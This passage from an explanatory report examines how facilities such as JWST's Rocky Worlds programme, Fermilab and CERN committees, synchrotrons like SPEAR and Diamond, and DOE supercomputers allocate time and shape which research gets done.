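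The programme, now called Rocky Worlds, has unusual rules limiting how its staff and advisers can benefit from it. STScI staff design and schedule the observations, and a council of eight to ten outside scientists advises them on which planets to observe and for how long. Neither staff nor council members may submit a paper until the data have been public for about a week. Staff on the programme also may not lead Hubble or Webb proposals directly associated with it, or take grant money from such proposals if they join them. These rules reduce the advantage of the people who run the programme, but those who proposed it still have influence, as three members of the working group joined the advisory council and a fourth, Néstor Espinoza, leads the programme.

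### What Rocky Worlds has found

Astronomers use Webb to test a planet for an atmosphere by observing it as it passes behind its star. The total light drops slightly when the planet disappears, and the size of the drop shows how much heat the planet's day side gives off. A planet close to its star usually keeps the same side facing it. Without air, that side becomes very hot and the drop is large. An atmosphere can make the drop smaller by carrying heat to the night side or, if it contains carbon dioxide, by absorbing light at the wavelength Webb is measuring.

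The effect is tiny, a drop of about 118 parts per million (one part in 8,500) for the first target, GJ 3929 b. Random error shrinks slowly with repetition. If all observations are equally good, four together have half the random error of one, and halving it again takes sixteen in total.

STScI therefore commits time in stages, according to its *Rocky Worlds DDT*. After a few observations, staff check whether they have detected the drop. If they have, later observations can be shorter or fewer. At a second checkpoint, they stop if the measurement is good enough to rule out the atmospheres they are testing for. An ordinary Webb panel cannot adjust an award in this way.

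Webb observed GJ 3929 b twice in July 2025. *The JWST Rocky Worlds DDT Program reveals GJ 3929b to likely be a bare rock* (Xue and colleagues, 2025), published by August, reported a drop in brightness of about 160 parts per million. *GJ 3929 b as the First Complete Rocky Worlds DDT Data Set* (Connors, Monaghan and colleagues, 2026) added two observations from early 2026 and reported a drop of 118 ± 22 parts per million. This result still fits a bare rock but leaves more room for a thin atmosphere. The data rule out only thick carbon dioxide atmospheres without a warm upper layer.

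The two later observations agreed poorly with the first two. In Connors and colleagues' analysis, the four values ranged from 60 to 190 parts per million, and a gap in the middle of the last observation made it nearly useless. They also found that a standard image-processing method could give different answers depending on how large an area around the star the analyst included. Open data made it easy for a second team to expose these problems, though a careful first team with exclusive access might have found them too.

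A bare-rock result for GJ 3929 b is unsurprising, because it ranked lowest of the nine targets first announced on the programme's own measure of how likely a planet is to have kept an atmosphere. STScI's *First Completed Rocky Worlds Program Observations Open New Era in Exoplanet Studies* (2026) describes the planet as a proving ground that the team chose partly because it was practical to observe. The result is therefore a poor test of whether the programme was worth 500 hours.

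Progress on the others has been slower than planned. By October 2026, according to the observing records, Webb had started on five planets and finished one, using just under 90 of the 500 hours. Large flares from the star affected the first two observations of one planet, which alone may need about 92 hours over nine visits. Some visits are now scheduled for November 2027, well after the expected finish.

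### Has it drawn astronomers to rocky planets?

Many astronomers were studying these planets before Rocky Worlds had produced much data. In April 2026, *Uniform Reinterpretation of Rocky Exoplanet Secondary Eclipse Observations* (2026) counted 18 rocky planets with published measurements of this kind, from Webb and other telescopes. In May, *A Climate-Constrained Bayesian Inverse Method for JWST Rocky Exoplanet Eclipse Spectra* (2026) counted nine relatively cool rocky planets with published Webb measurements, seven of which looked airless. Rocky Worlds had observed only GJ 3929 b by then, so the measurements for at least eight of the nine came from other programmes.

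Some researchers work on both reserved and ordinary programmes. Hannah Diamond-Lowe, the deputy lead of Rocky Worlds, also leads the Hot Rocks Survey, which won its Webb time in the ordinary competition. Björn Benneke, a member of the working group, and Lisa Dang, who leads another Webb programme on rocky planets, both co-wrote Connors and colleagues' paper. This overlap suggests that the early papers came from researchers who would have been working on rocky planets anyway. The overlap is not improper, and experts are the obvious people to analyse the data.

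Rocky Worlds seems to have added a set of cooler planets that need long, repeated observations, together with Hubble measurements of their stars' ultraviolet light. A panel with limited hours would find such a project hard to approve, for the same reasons that kept large proposals off Hubble. The programme has therefore changed which planets Webb observes and how thoroughly it observes them.

Rocky Worlds may also be starting to change what other astronomers propose. STScI published its final list of planets six weeks before the Cycle 5 deadline, which gave applicants time to plan around it (Diamond-Lowe, 2026, *STScI Town Hall*). In May 2026, Diamond-Lowe (2026) reported that committees had approved programmes to complement Rocky Worlds in both Cycle 4 and Cycle 5, some of them using X-ray telescopes. If those teams would not otherwise have applied, the Director's 500 hours also influenced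 how other telescope time was used. She also reported 764 file downloads and the launch of a public data-analysis challenge, but these show interest in the data rather than a change of subject.

Webb's subject categories are too broad to show a shift from giant planets to rocky ones. STScI could look for that shift by counting proposals on rocky planets around M dwarfs before and after it announced the targets, and by checking how many came from people who had never worked on such planets. If the whole increase came from established teams, that would mean the programme had changed their plans but had not yet brought anyone new into the subject.

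## How did accelerator committees direct particle physics?

Accelerator committees mostly approve whole experiments that run for years, so they make far fewer awards than telescope committees, and each award matters more. The earlier decision about which machine to build, made by a laboratory and the governments that fund it, often matters even more.

### Approving a whole experiment

Fermilab, a US national laboratory near Chicago, based its access rules on a complaint about Brookhaven National Laboratory, which gave east coast physicists preference for beam time, according to Hoddeson and Kolb's *Vision to Reality* (2011). In 1963 Leon Lederman, who used Brookhaven's accelerator, proposed a "truly national laboratory" that would admit any physicist with a competitive proposal and use advisory committees to keep allocation fair. Fermilab's founders adopted much of this plan. Outside users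 were to carry out 75 per cent of the research and resident staff the rest, and an external Program Advisory Committee advised the director.

Approved experiments could still face poor working conditions. Fermilab's first director, Robert Wilson, supplied little equipment because he thought expensive facilities could hold back better ideas. Users complained about leaky tunnels while he spent much of the budget on a more powerful accelerator. Lederman, who succeeded him, spent more on each experiment and approved fewer, and he and the committee cut the number drastically as experiments grew in the 1980s. He also asked whether each team needed everything it had requested, whereas Webb's reviewers are not allowed to trim a request.

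A refusal is also harder to get around at an accelerator than at a telescope. The cosmologist Rocky Kolb explained in *A Thousand Invisible Cords Binding Astronomy and High-Energy Physics* (2007) that particle physicists who want to use a detector have to join the team that runs it, rather than apply for a day or a week of use. One team, ATLAS at the European laboratory CERN, then had 1,900 physicists from 164 institutions. Teams also kept their data to themselves, releasing only what their publications required.

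An astronomer who is refused telescope time can use archival data or try a smaller telescope, but a particle physicist in 2007 usually had no archive, and few accelerators reach the highest energies. If the committees at all of those accelerators refused an experiment, that line of work could end, or at least have to wait for another machine.

### The race for the W and Z

In the 1970s, many particle physicists wanted to find the W and Z, the particles that carry the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. Theorists expected both to be very heavy, and making a heavy particle takes a lot of energy. Fermilab's main accelerator could bring protons to about 500 GeV (billion electron volts), but it fired them at a stationary target. Most of the energy then goes into carrying the debris forward. For a fast proton of energy E striking a proton at rest, whose mass is equivalent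 to about 0.94 GeV, the energy available to make new particles is roughly:

available energy = √(2 × 0.94 × E)

When a 500 GeV proton hits a stationary one, about 31 GeV is available to make new particles. Making a W boson takes about 80 GeV, and a Z about 91. If two 250 GeV proton beams collide head-on instead, all 500 GeV is available, although each quark inside the protons carries only part of it.

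In 1975 and 1976 the physicist Carlo Rubbia proposed turning Fermilab's main accelerator into a collider of this kind. Wilson and his advisory committee rejected the idea. Rubbia took it to CERN, which accepted it, and experiments there found both particles in 1983.

In 1978, when Lederman had been chosen as director but had not fully taken over, Fermilab reconsidered whether to compete with CERN for the W and Z particles. Competing would have meant giving up Wilson's planned accelerator, the Energy Doubler, at least for the foreseeable future. The Doubler used superconducting magnets to reach about twice the energy. Lederman asked three outside experts whether it would work and invited all the laboratory's physicists to a meeting on 11 November. After 18 hours of argument, he decided to leave the W and Z to CERN and finish the Doubler. It was ready in 1983 and became the basis of the Tevatron,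 designed for collisions at close to 2,000 GeV.

The advisory committee had therefore helped make one important decision, but the director and the laboratory's physicists made the next. Every experiment at Fermilab depended on that second decision, including those the committee had already approved. Money limited both decisions, and Lederman later described the research programme he inherited as "hostage to an under-funded Saver project" (the Saver was another name for the Doubler).

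It is harder to say whether access decisions led physicists to study the weak force in the first place. When theorists predict a particle and laboratories build machines that can look for it, the results can attract more theorists and more proposals for beam time, while questions that need a different machine get less attention. Physicists can reply that the W and Z had about the masses that theory had predicted, which no committee could have arranged. Both accounts may be right, since laboratories can decide which predictions get tested without controlling the results.

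Fermilab's refusal seems to have changed where physicists found the W and Z more than whether they looked for them. CERN had a suitable accelerator and was willing to convert it into a collider. If CERN had refused too, the search might have had to wait for the Tevatron or another new collider. Having a second laboratory with its own committee and budget gave the field some protection against one committee's mistake.

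### Which experiments paid off?

Researchers have used Fermilab's detailed records to compare what its experiments produced. *Optimal research team composition* (Perović, Radovanović and colleagues, 2016) found that smaller teams were more productive. *Machine learning in scientific grant review* (Sikimić and Radovanović, 2022) then examined 67 experiments run between 1974 and 2003. Sikimić and Radovanović had both worked on the earlier study and used the same method on the same laboratory's records, so their results are not independent confirmation.

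For each experiment, they counted the researchers who proposed it, the teams they belonged to and the number of days it lasted. They then sorted its papers into six groups, from those with no citations to those with at least 250. The method, data envelopment analysis, gives each experiment a score:

efficiency = weighted papers ÷ weighted resources

For each experiment, the method chooses the weights that give it the highest possible score, provided that no experiment in the sample would exceed 100 per cent with the same weights. Sikimić and Radovanović added a rule that papers in a more-cited group must count for at least as much as those in a less-cited one. In a simple case, researchers are the only resource and all papers are of one kind. If the best experiment produces five papers with 10 researchers, an experiment that needs 40 researchers to produce five papers scores 25 per cent.

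The average score was 32 per cent, and four experiments scored 100. Sikimić and Radovanović write that nine scored above 80 per cent, but their table lists only five. In the model they fitted to the scores, the most efficient experiments had one or two teams and lasted less than 500 days. They suggest that researchers should expect few breakthroughs after about 1,500 days.

They also tested whether a proposal's team size, number of teams and duration could predict its score. Their best model's predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average, a large error when the average score is 32. They recommend using such predictions only alongside expert review, partly because applicants could otherwise tailor proposals to the algorithm.

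The scores are fragile, as one pair of experiments shows. Experiment 770, a study of neutrinos, scored 100 per cent and served as a standard for 58 others. It was a rerun of experiment 744, which scored 10 per cent. Papers that combined data from both runs may have been credited to the later one, which would make the first look wasteful and the second unusually efficient. Since the scores are relative, an error in experiment 770's record would affect most of the other scores.

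Citations also reflect how many people work on a subject, so a committee that favoured popular topics could score well even if it neglected better ideas. Two of the four lowest-scoring experiments were small searches for muons, heavier relatives of the electron, coming directly from collisions. A short experiment may attract few citations because it settles a narrow question that nobody needs to revisit.

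The sample also can't show whether the committee chose well, because it contains no rejected proposals. Its 67 experiments have proposal numbers between 305 and 882, a range of 578 numbers. The others presumably include both rejected proposals and approved experiments that the researchers left out, such as instrument calibrations and precision measurements. As at observatories, the rejected proposals produced no results to compare with those of the approved experiments.

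Perović, in *Team and Project Composition in Big Physics Experiments*, goes further and suggests that smaller teams also choose better projects than large, centralised ones. If so, Lederman's committee gave up some of that advantage when it cut the number of experiments to make room for bigger ones. But papers per researcher is a poor measure for judging that decision. No small team could have built the collider detectors that Fermilab added in the 1980s, and an experiment that needs hundreds of people to answer its question will look inefficient beside one with an easier question.

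### Choosing the machine

The choice of a new collider determines whether some experiments will be possible, decades before a committee reviews them. CERN's member states are now choosing one. CERN's main machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), smashes protons together in a 27-kilometre ring and is due to run, after an upgrade, until 2041. On 22 May 2026, the CERN Council, which represents the member states, adopted a new European Strategy for Particle Physics. It names the electron–positron Future Circular Collider (FCC-ee) as the preferred successor. The FCC-ee would collide electrons with their antimatter counterparts in a ring of about 90 kilometres, mainly to study the Higgs boson, the particle discovered at the LHC in 2012 and linked to how other particles get their mass.

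The strategy process began in March 2024 and drew on 263 written submissions, according to Heise's *CERN Council Decides on Strategy Update* (2026). The CERN Council's *Resolution on the 2026 Update of the European Strategy for Particle Physics* (2026) describes support for FCC-ee among the member states' particle physicists as overwhelming. But the Council had already narrowed the question. It asked the strategy group for a plan focused particularly on "a next collider at CERN", with ranked alternatives in case the first choice proved impossible. Physicists could argue about which collider to build, and the group also set priorities for other experiments, but the main request did not cover a European programme without a new collider. STScI narrowed the question in a similar way when it asked a working group how best to observe exoplanets.

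The alternatives show how much the physics depends on the design. In the table, electroweak physics means precise study of the W and Z bosons and related forces, and flavour physics means study of how quarks and similar particles change type. The top quark is the heaviest known particle. The costs and comparisons come from the strategy, except the Swiss franc estimate, which comes from Swissinfo's *Gigantic new CERN collider aims to unlock secrets of universe*.

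| Machine | Construction cost | What physicists could study |
|---|---|---|
| FCC-ee | About 15 billion Swiss francs | Higgs, electroweak, flavour and top-quark physics, and the strong force |
| Reduced FCC-ee | About 15 per cent less | A narrower, less precise programme, possibly without the top quark |
| LCF, a straight collider, at 550 GeV | About the same as FCC-ee | Higgs and top quark, with weaker electroweak and flavour physics |
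| CLIC, another straight collider, at 550 GeV | About 60 per cent of FCC-ee | Similar to LCF |
| LEP3, in the LHC's tunnel | Much lower | Higgs, electroweak and flavour physics, but no top quark |
| LHeC, in the LHC's tunnel | Much lower | Mainly the strong force and the structure of the proton |

If CERN built LEP3, no later committee could allocate beam time to the top quark, however good the proposals were. The fallback version of FCC-ee could have the same effect, because CERN could cancel the top-quark run to save money. It could also save money by building two experiments instead of four, which would leave fewer teams with a place on the machine. According to the strategy, CERN could reverse these cuts if it later found more money.

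The choice also commits money and people for decades. Superinteressante's *Comitê europeu oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo* (2026) reported that about half the construction cost would go to the tunnel and that FCC-ee would run from about 2045 to 2070. CERN would then replace it with a far more powerful proton collider in the same tunnel. The LHC likewise occupies a tunnel that CERN began digging in 1983 for an earlier electron–positron collider and plans to use until 2041.

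The proton collider would need technology that does not yet exist. Some scientists therefore worry that committing to the plan could lock in the whole field, according to in.gr's *Πράσινο φως του CERN για τον διάδοχο του Μεγάλου Επιταχυντή Αδρονίων* (2026). The strategy recommends support for smaller experiments on neutrinos, dark matter and other subjects, but it allows additional CERN experiments outside the laboratory's accelerator-based programmes only if CERN has enough resources for its primary mission.

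CERN has pledges for part of the new collider's cost, but not all of it. The Council calls the strategy a scientific vision rather than a funding decision, and aims to decide on the machine by 2028. *Nachfolger des LHC* (WinFuture, October 2026) reported that CERN faced difficult negotiations over the cost of about 16 billion euros. Governments can also cancel a machine after construction has started, as the US Congress did with the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, recalls that Fermilab's physicists were still sad about the cancellation years later. A strategy like this may direct what physicists design and train for over many years, even if the machine is never built.

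### Should astronomy work this way?

In *Fundamentalist physics*, the astrophysicist Simon White (2007) warned that astronomy was adopting particle physicists' habits and that an alliance between the two fields over dark energy could damage astronomy. Dark energy is the name for whatever is speeding up the universe's expansion. Particle physicists considered it a fundamental problem, but only astronomers could measure it, so the two groups joined in supporting large surveys of the sky.

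He compared Hubble with WMAP, a satellite that mapped faint radiation left over from the early universe. Both were great successes. WMAP was an experiment that one team designed to make one kind of measurement, and its main results were those the team had planned. Hubble was an observatory that many teams proposed uses for after launch, and it became best known for discoveries outside its original scientific case. White pointed out that most astronomers had forgotten that case and most of the early programmes meant to carry it out, except the Key Project on the Hubble constant.

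His objection to dark-energy surveys was partly about risk. WMAP worked so well because the early universe was simple and physicists could calculate what to expect. Dark-energy surveys rely on supernovae and galaxies, which are complicated. Distant supernovae, for instance, exploded in younger galaxies than nearby ones and might differ slightly in brightness for that reason. More observations reduce random errors but leave such a bias in place:

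total error = √(random error² + bias²)

Suppose 100 supernovae give a random error of 2 per cent, and a hidden bias adds an error of 1 per cent. The total error is about 2.2 per cent. With 10,000 supernovae, the random error falls to 0.2 per cent, but the bias keeps the total at about 1 per cent. Observing 100 times as many supernovae has only cut the total error roughly in half. White argued that much of the money is wasted if the survey's data have no other use.

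He also feared that these surveys would displace general observatories. A dark-energy project could win support from both astronomers and particle physicists, while a new X-ray or radio telescope could count only on astronomers. White also described a rush to label projects as dark-energy research to improve their chances of funding.

Rocky Kolb replied that astronomy had room for both kinds of project. He pointed to the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, in which about 200 scientists from 13 institutions mapped a large part of the northern sky. By January 2007, more than 1,376 papers had the survey's name in their titles. Kolb disclosed that his institutions belonged to the survey and that he had served on a US task force on dark energy. He also described searches for dark matter made of compact, unlit objects, which would briefly make the stars behind them look brighter. The searches seemed to rule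 out such objects as the explanation for our galaxy's dark matter, but they found planets around other stars and produced a large database on stars that vary in brightness.

These examples count against White's claim that a single-purpose survey leaves little for anyone else. But Kolb picked successes, and White had already cited Sloan as a survey that began with fairly narrow goals and then served many others. The two largely agreed on the remedy. White wanted surveys to record more than their main goal required, and wanted funders to rank projects partly by what they would make possible across astronomy. Kolb wanted particle physicists to release their data as astronomers did, even if that left less money for the detector.

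White and Kolb disagreed more about money. Kolb recalled that astronomers had once feared Hubble would deprive ground-based telescopes of funding, which had not happened. But Hubble is the kind of general observatory White wanted to protect, so its history is weak evidence about single-purpose projects. Kolb also argued that collaborations with physicists often bring in new funding, though he admitted they don't always. A better test would be to track both fields' budgets and check whether funders delayed general observatories to pay for surveys.

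White considered the effect on young scientists the most serious danger. He thought ambitious students would avoid a field where they would spend years on a small part of someone else's project. Between 1975 and 2006, the share of papers in the main astronomy journals with a single author fell from over 40 per cent to 9 per cent, while the share with six or more rose from under 3 per cent to almost 28 per cent. Kolb answered that particle physics still attracted creative young people despite its huge teams. White's figures don't show who was right, since much of the period came before astronomers discovered dark energy, and neither he nor Kolb counted the students who chose another field.

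## How did synchrotrons come to serve biology and materials science?

Synchrotrons began as machines for particle physics, and the X-rays that biologists and materials scientists now travel to use were once a waste product. Electrons emit these X-rays when magnets bend their path. In a storage ring the electrons circle for hours, so the X-rays are steady enough for experiments.

Equipment on each beamline selects a wavelength before the light reaches the sample. In protein crystallography, X-rays scatter off a crystal of identical molecules and form a pattern of spots, from which researchers calculate where the atoms are. In absorption spectroscopy, they vary the wavelength to find out which atoms surround a particular element in a material such as a catalyst. A biologist and a metallurgist may work at the same ring on the same day, but each beamline suits only some techniques, so the choice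 of which beamlines to build limits what visitors can later study.

### Using the spare X-rays

Hallonsten (2009), in *Small science on big machines*, recounts how William Spicer, a Stanford professor, wrote in 1968 to the director of SLAC, a US particle physics laboratory. Spicer asked about using the X-rays from SPEAR, a planned storage ring, to study solids. SLAC reported in 1972 that this posed little risk to the particle physicists' experiments. Burton Richter, who had helped design the ring, modified a vacuum chamber for about $25,000, had a hole drilled in the shielding wall and bought the newcomers a garden shed for their equipment.

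The US National Science Foundation (NSF) then had to choose between Stanford and Harvard. Harvard's group wanted more than $4 million to turn an entire ring into an X-ray source. Stanford's group asked for about $1.2 million to use a ring that another agency already paid to run. The NSF chose Stanford, and Harvard's accelerator closed.

The cheaper option left X-ray users with no control over the machine. SLAC charged them nothing for the X-rays, but its ground rules forbade them to interfere with particle physics. Herman Winick, who dealt with both groups, recalled physicists changing the schedule while X-ray users were flying in from the East Coast.

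Stanford opened the project to outside researchers in May 1974 and judged proposals on merit, a system it copied from SLAC's particle physicists. Nineteen groups came in the first year. The X-rays were about 100,000 times as intense as those from the best laboratory sources, and one researcher collected as much absorption data in three days as in the previous ten years.

Even so, many X-ray scientists saw no reason to stop using their own equipment, so Spicer and his colleague Sebastian Doniach went looking for users. One was Keith Hodgson, a new assistant professor of chemistry at Stanford, who knew X-ray crystallography but nothing about the project. His group brought a camera from campus, lined it up by hand and published data on protein crystals in 1976. Access gave him a much better instrument for a technique he already used.

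A discovery in particle physics then took away most of the useful X-rays. In November 1974, Richter's team found a new particle, the J/psi, with each beam at 1.5 GeV, and SLAC kept the ring near that energy to study it. For a given bend in the beam, the energy of the X-rays depends steeply on the energy of the electrons:

typical X-ray energy ∝ (electron energy)³

Halving the electron energy therefore cuts the typical X-ray energy to an eighth. SPEAR could reach nearly 4 GeV, but at 1.5 GeV it produced none of the hard, penetrating X-rays that three stations on the first beamline needed. Users called this the "X-ray drought", and it lasted almost four years.

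A wiggler ended the shortage of hard X-rays in 1978. This row of strong magnets bends the beam sharply from side to side, which produces hard X-rays even at low electron energies. The particle physicists agreed to try it partly because they could switch it off. They kept it because it let the ring hold more current, which gave them more collisions.

### Getting time of their own

In January 1976, SLAC's director, Wolfgang Panofsky, promised X-ray users half of SPEAR's running time once the laboratory's next ring was in regular use. The promise helped win NSF money for an expansion in 1977 and took effect in October 1979.

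It proved unreliable, because SLAC's newer machines needed the same staff and the same linear accelerator that filled SPEAR with electrons. X-ray users had 129 scheduled days in 1980, 41 in 1984, 202 in 1985 and none in 1988. In 1989 they had 54, and the machine delivered only 43 per cent of that time, or about 23 days.

X-ray users had been entitled to half of SPEAR's running time, but they could make little use of it in years when someone else needed the equipment that supplied the ring with electrons. The US Department of Energy, which had taken over from the NSF in 1982, paid for a separate injector to supply them. In February 1992, SPEAR began its first run solely for X-ray users, who were scheduled for 204 days that year and received about 157.

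It is less clear that these decisions created the field. In *Study of SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory explores the state of "Big Science"* (2015), a SLAC news release, Hallonsten described the worldwide growth of synchrotron research as almost a force of nature. The German laboratory DESY made a similar shift away from particle physics. Stanford's decisions probably had more effect on when American scientists got hard X-rays than on whether they got them at all.

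### The biologists arrive

The National Research Council's *Major User Facilities* (1999) reports 2,135 users at American synchrotrons in 1990 and 4,296 at six of them in 1997–98. Life scientists' share rose from 9 to 33 per cent. Materials scientists' share fell from 47 to 33 per cent, but their number still grew from about 1,000 to more than 1,400. These figures imply that life scientists accounted for more than half of the growth in users.

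The National Research Council's *Management Models* (1999) reports that planners in the 1980s neither anticipated these users' needs nor budgeted for them. Two large new rings then opened, and around the same time biologists adopted a method of solving protein structures that relies on a synchrotron's adjustable wavelength. The 1990 figure was also unusually low, since Stanford scheduled only 31 days for X-ray users that year. More hours alone would not explain the shift between subjects, because materials scientists could apply for them too.

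User counts can't show whether anyone changed subject, because a biologist who had studied a protein with a laboratory X-ray tube counts as a new synchrotron user even if the protein is the same. There is better evidence that biologists changed which structures they attempted, moving towards larger and harder targets such as viruses and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells.

User numbers also affected budgets. In 1997, a Department of Energy panel gave lower priority to the running costs of Berkeley's four-year-old Advanced Light Source than to spending on three other synchrotrons. The panel's co-chair pointed out that Berkeley's synchrotron had a 50 per cent larger operating budget than Stanford's but fewer than half as many users. The department cut Berkeley's synchrotron budget by 10 per cent within weeks. Such reviews give a laboratory a reason to attract fields with many small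 groups, such as crystallography. The panel may instead have ranked Berkeley low because it preferred hard X-rays, while Berkeley specialised in softer ones.

### Buying a share of the time

The Department of Energy could not afford to equip dozens of beamlines at Brookhaven's National Synchrotron Light Source, so it let teams from companies, universities and other agencies build and staff their own. In return, each team received 75 per cent of the time at its beamline, which it divided among its members. Other researchers competed for the rest through peer review.

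On a beamline with 200 days a year, the team would have 150 and outsiders 50. If outsiders requested 100 days, they would be oversubscribed by a factor of 2, however their proposals compared with the team's own projects. Some teams were large communities. Moffat's *At Brookhaven Lab an Exercise in Scientific Collectivism* described one with more than 60 scientists, who called themselves communal and even socialist.

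By 1999, outside teams staffed 59 of Brookhaven's 72 stations. Outside teams also ran every sector in use at the Advanced Photon Source, a larger ring at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, because Congress had not paid for a full set of beamlines. Hallonsten reports that Argonne's teams were good at raising money for specialised stations but coordinated poorly, and that maintenance and support for visitors suffered.

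Brookhaven's shares were still in place in 2010. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *FY10 Beamline Guide*, teams ran 39 of its 60 beamlines and reserved 25 per cent of the time on them for general users. Staff ran the other 21 and reserved at least half. If all the beamlines ran for equal time, general users were guaranteed about a third of the total.

Argonne has reduced its teams' shares of beam time. The Advanced Photon Source's *BES Light Source Partnership Model* (2023) set new terms for when the ring reopened after a rebuild. Teams from universities and other public agencies must normally leave at least 50 per cent of the time to general users, though their own members may compete for that time too. Companies and national security programmes negotiate their own figures. Argonne reviews each team's scientific output at least every five years, and a team that fails a review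 and then makes too little progress loses its place.

The design of a beamline probably influenced which subjects were studied more than the reserved days did. Outsiders who won time in the remaining 25 per cent had to use whatever instrument the team had built, so a station for protein crystals brought in more protein crystallographers.

A country can also get a share of beam time by helping to run beamlines abroad. The Canadian Light Source, Canada's national synchrotron, supports two at Argonne. Canadian users receive 20 per cent of the time on one and 15 per cent on the other, and 15 per cent in some of Argonne's other sectors.

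The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded synchrotrons to support biology. By 1999, it was contributing more than $12 million to beamlines at four synchrotrons. It then paid half of the $58 million cost of rebuilding SPEAR, which reopened as a much brighter source after the work finished in 2003. Lab Manager's *Brookhaven Lab Receives $28 Million to Support Crystallography Facility* reported a joint NIH and Department of Energy grant for crystallography at Brookhaven.

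This money attracted biologists, but it was also a response to their existing use of synchrotrons. Life scientists already used about 30 per cent of synchrotron time when the agencies agreed to share the cost of upgrades, according to the National Research Council's *Cooperative Stewardship Model* (1999). NIH's leaders had recognised that their mission depended on these machines. NIH's contribution may therefore have sustained the growth more than it started it.

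The council warned against sharing running costs in the same way. Four divisions of the Department of Energy had shared the running costs of a research reactor at Brookhaven. When one cut its contribution, the others had to pay more, and they soon could not afford to. The reactor narrowly avoided a shutdown. The council therefore wanted one agency to run each core machine, while partners paid for stations or, if necessary, for individual upgrades.

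It also rejected general user fees, because willingness to pay could replace merit in deciding who gets time. The teams' shares are open to a similar objection, since a team that pays for a beamline gets most of that beamline's hours without outside review. One defence is that a team adds equipment others can use, while a fee only buys hours on existing equipment.

Britain tried a different form of payment in the late 1990s. Researchers competed for grants against projects that needed no large facility, and winners received "tickets" worth the actual cost of their beam time. Reviewers could then consider whether the money would do more good elsewhere, which is easy to ignore when beam time is free.

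Australia's Science and Industry Endowment Fund paid for public research agencies to use the Australian Synchrotron, although their scientists still had to win time on merit. The fund supported 243 projects there between 2012 and 2016. CSIRO, the national science agency, cites a consultants' estimate that the benefits were worth 68 times the cost. But it describes only three of the projects, and their benefits, such as cheaper gold exploration, were still potential. CSIRO also says that the agencies would otherwise have had limited access. Testing how much research the fund added would require comparing the agencies' scientists with similar scientists outside the scheme.

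### Blocks of time and urgent requests

Crystallographers often can't predict months ahead which of their crystals will be good enough to use. A block allocation gives a group beam time to divide among its own projects. If a group with ten proteins wins 12 days over a year and gets good crystals of only three, it can spend all 12 days on those three. Separate awards for each protein might leave most of the days unused.

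The arrangement also saves reviewers from reading ten proposals, but the committee gives up control over which projects go ahead. If the group drops its most difficult proteins in favour of easier ones, the list of awards looks the same. Stanford has helped crystallographers in another way. When Hallonsten studied the laboratory, it called for crystallography proposals three times a year instead of two and skipped the outside review that it required in other fields.

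The COVID-19 pandemic created a much more urgent demand in 2020. At least ten facilities offered rapid access for work on the virus, according to Lightsources.org's *Lightsource research on SARS-CoV-2*, and supercomputing centres made similar offers. Spain's ALBA synchrotron opened all its beamlines to requests for this work, and Brookhaven shortened the application process for structural biologists.

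DESY, which had a fast-track access route, announced on 25 March 2020 that a team would examine coronavirus proteins with X-rays. By 23 April, the X-ray screening had identified potential drug candidates. DESY announced a promising one on 2 April 2021, more than 11 months later. Quick access could shorten the wait for X-rays, but the team still had to find out which candidates were worth pursuing.

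These calls gave a chosen subject priority within weeks, but they are a poor guide to what reserving time would do in an ordinary year. Many scientists already wanted to study the virus and had suitable methods, and travel restrictions kept other users away. For a time, the Advanced Photon Source supported mainly COVID-19 research, critical drug-company work and experiments that users could run remotely or by mailing in samples. In a normal year, reserved time would displace more people who were ready to use it.

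### Does it matter where the machine is?

Diamond Light Source, Britain's national synchrotron, opened in January 2007 at Harwell, near Oxford. Harwell was already a scientific centre and might have grown anyway, so simply counting papers before and after would exaggerate Diamond's effect. Helmers and Overman (2017), in *My precious! The location and diffusion of scientific research*, therefore compared Harwell with the runner-up site, Daresbury in Cheshire. The government had first planned to build Diamond at Daresbury, beside the older synchrotron it would replace, but chose Harwell in 2000 after a fierce dispute.

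The comparison uses growth near Daresbury to estimate what would have happened near Harwell without Diamond. In an invented example, researchers near each site publish 1,000 articles a year at first. If output then rises to 1,200 near Daresbury and 1,332 near Harwell, the Harwell figure is 11 per cent higher than expected.

In a summary for the London School of Economics (LSE), Helmers and Overman write that scientists within 25 kilometres of the Diamond synchrotron produced around 11 per cent more articles over 2000–2010 because of their proximity to it. Some of the increase came from researchers who used the synchrotron. The rest came from papers that made no direct use of it. They attribute this part to scientists learning from one another.

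They also asked whether each scientist had become more productive:

articles = number of scientists × articles per scientist

The increase came mainly from a rise in the number of scientists. If 100 people write two articles each, 11 more people working at the same rate would raise the total from 200 to 222. Helmers and Overman found that the additional scientists were new, rather than existing scientists who had moved to the area.

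Daresbury is a reasonable comparison because it nearly won, but if losing the national synchrotron reduced research there, the 11 per cent reflects that decline as well as Harwell's gain. The data also cover only the first four years after Diamond opened, and the effect could have grown as the area attracted more investment. Remote access may since have made distance less important. About 10 per cent of Stanford's users already ran their crystallography experiments remotely when Hallonsten studied the laboratory.

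The result is good evidence that a large facility can increase research nearby. It doesn't show whether the new scientists would otherwise have studied another subject, or the same subject in another city. Newcomers have few earlier papers to compare, so answering that would require national figures for each field. If protein crystallography grew around Harwell but shrank by the same amount elsewhere in Britain, Diamond would have moved the research without adding any.

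## What have supercomputing centres achieved by reserving hours for priorities?

A synchrotron beamline suits only a few techniques, but a supercomputer can run almost any program that researchers adapt to it. The choice of machine therefore rules out fewer subjects, so a government that wants to favour particular subjects has to do it mainly through how it allocates hours.

### Three routes to the same machines

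The US Department of Energy owns two of the largest research computers, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory. Up to 60 per cent of their time goes to INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), a yearly competition open to researchers in any subject and any country. Another 30 per cent goes to the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), which serves the department's priorities. The directors of the two centres award the last 10 per cent, according to *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026).

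Panels of outside experts rank INCITE proposals within each discipline. The centres' managers then choose the winners, subject to the department's approval, and may award less time than a team requested. For 2026, INCITE (2025) announced awards to 75 projects. Applicants requested 2.2 times as much time as was awarded on Frontier and 1.8 times as much on Aurora, far below Webb's ratio of 12.5. But reviewers judged 88 per cent of the 142 proposals worth supporting, so about 50 of those received no time.

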